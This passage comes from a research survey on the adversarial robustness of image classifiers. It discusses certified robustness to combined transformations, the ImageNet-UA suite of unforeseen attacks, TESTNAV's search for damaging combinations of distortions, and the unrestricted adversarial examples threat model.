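Other certificates for compositions have had mixed results. *CC-Cert* (2021) certified an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on at least 47% of images against either a brightness or a contrast change of up to 40%, but on none when an attacker could make both. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports better certificates than earlier smoothing methods for most of the transformations it tested, including contrast combined with a shift. *GSmooth* (2022) extended smoothing to single changes that earlier methods could not certify, such as defocus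 blur and pixelation.

The most recent work gives guarantees that do not depend on chance, but it has tested only one transformation at a time. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of angles into small intervals and calculates linear upper and lower limits on each pixel's value within an interval. A verification program then works out which scores the network could give to any picture between those limits. The method certified 65% of 100 CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, with 74% accuracy on unaltered images. It took 1.9 seconds per image at the faster setting, while the method it builds on took about 40 minutes. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees. Cohen and colleagues say that the same mathematics applies to compositions of transformations. *Verification of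 Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) verifies several geometric changes at once, but for networks that control a moving system, not for classifiers.

The main weakness of this approach is its dependence on having few parameters. Li and colleagues can sample a range of angles densely, but nobody can do the same for the 2,048 displacements of a flow attack on a CIFAR-10 image. Their certificates for rotations and shifts therefore don't cover StAdv, even when StAdv moves every pixel less than a permitted rotation would.

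### Attacks withheld from training

A defender who cannot list every attack in advance can at least test a network on attacks that were not used in training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built the ImageNet-UA test suite for this purpose, with four attacks they designed. They found that existing defences gave little protection against unforeseen attacks, and that tests with L-infinity noise measured only a narrow part of robustness.

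Like MultiRobustBench, the suite scores a network relative to specialists. It sums the network's accuracy under an attack at several strengths and divides by the total for networks trained against that attack. This keeps a weak attack from making every defence look good. A 2023 revision led by Kaufmann raised the number of new attacks to eighteen and switched to average accuracy at a medium strength. The average is easier to interpret, but unlike MultiRobustBench's worst-case score, it can hide a complete failure under one attack. All these suites apply one attack type to each picture, so none measures robustness to combinations of attacks.

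Some training does carry over to new kinds of damage. Li and colleagues tested their networks smoothed for blur, shifts, brightness and contrast on about 20 types of severe damage, such as fog, snow and frost. Accuracy was 67.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network, and 21.9% on ImageNet, compared with 18.3%. The damage was random, so these figures don't measure what an attacker could achieve.

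In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) test combinations of distortions. For images, they combine speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, each at six levels including zero, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 settings. They apply each setting to 10,000 TinyImageNet images and record how far accuracy falls and how closely the images still resemble the originals. They measure resemblance with SSIM or with KID, which compares the network activations of two whole collections of images.

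TESTNAV looks for the settings with the best trade-offs between lowering accuracy and keeping SSIM high. Suppose setting A lowers accuracy by 30 points at an SSIM of 0.90, B by 20 points at 0.85, and C by 40 points at 0.70. A beats B on both measures, so B drops out. A and C stay because neither beats the other on both. The remaining settings form the Pareto front. TESTNAV searches for this front with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies and mixes the best settings found so far.

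Arif and colleagues also ran all 1,296 settings to find the true front.

| Types of damage combined | Settings tested | On the front, SSIM | On the front, KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Two | 150 | 12 | 7 |
| Three | 500 | 4 | 14 |
| Four | 625 | 2 | 2 |

Most settings on the front combine at least two types of change (18 of 27 with SSIM and 23 of 27 with KID), but there are also far more combinations than single changes. With SSIM, 45% of the single-type settings are on the front, compared with 8% of the pairs and less than 1% of the larger combinations. The result shows that some combinations lower accuracy more than any single change that preserves the pictures equally well, but not that combining usually helps.

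TESTNAV applies the same setting to every picture and does not use the network's gradients, so an attacker who adapts the change to each picture could cause more errors. Its results still depend on the choice of distance, since SSIM and KID lead to different combinations. Arif and colleagues also did not ask people how the pictures looked.

### Any picture whose class is clear

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) drops the requirement that an adversarial image resemble a starting image. The attacker may submit any picture, with or without a starting image, as long as people agree on what it shows. The paper proposes a contest in which a classifier must tell birds from bicycles. An attacker might photograph a bicycle from a strange angle, draw one, or rotate, recolour and add noise to an existing photograph. The classifier loses if it confidently calls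 the bicycle a bird. It may decline to answer when it is unsure, but it must answer on most ordinary pictures.

This threat model includes every combination attack that preserves the class, however visible the changes are. Hsiung and colleagues' wide colour limits therefore fit this model better than a perceptual one.

The drawback is that only people can decide whether a picture is permitted. PGD needs a rule that it can apply thousands of times per picture, and a panel cannot provide that. A classifier that survives the contest has survived only the attacks that people tried, and no certificate can cover a set that nobody can define formally. The paper contributed rules for a contest, so it is not evidence that a classifier can meet this standard.

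### Whether attackers need to go unnoticed

Gilmer and colleagues support dropping the similarity requirement for security research. They looked for a realistic situation in which an attacker would have to keep the changed image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling one. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker who can choose the starting picture can submit one that the classifier already gets wrong. Kang and colleagues also think attackers are unlikely to keep to small changes in an Lp norm.

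Imperceptible changes are still useful for studying what a classifier has learned. If people cannot tell two pictures apart, both must have the same correct label, so human raters do not need to check whether it changed. If the classifier labels the pictures differently, it relies on something people do not see, whether or not an attacker would exploit it. A visible change may make the picture ambiguous, and the classifier's answer may then be defensible.

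The two positions conflict only when a paper uses one kind of test to support the other kind of claim. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has no reason to keep a warp below 1.6 pixels, so robustness to slight combinations is little evidence that a copyright filter will catch him. Testing a noise-trained network with a faint warp added to the noise shows instead whether the network has learned to ignore slight changes in general or mainly the kind it saw in training.
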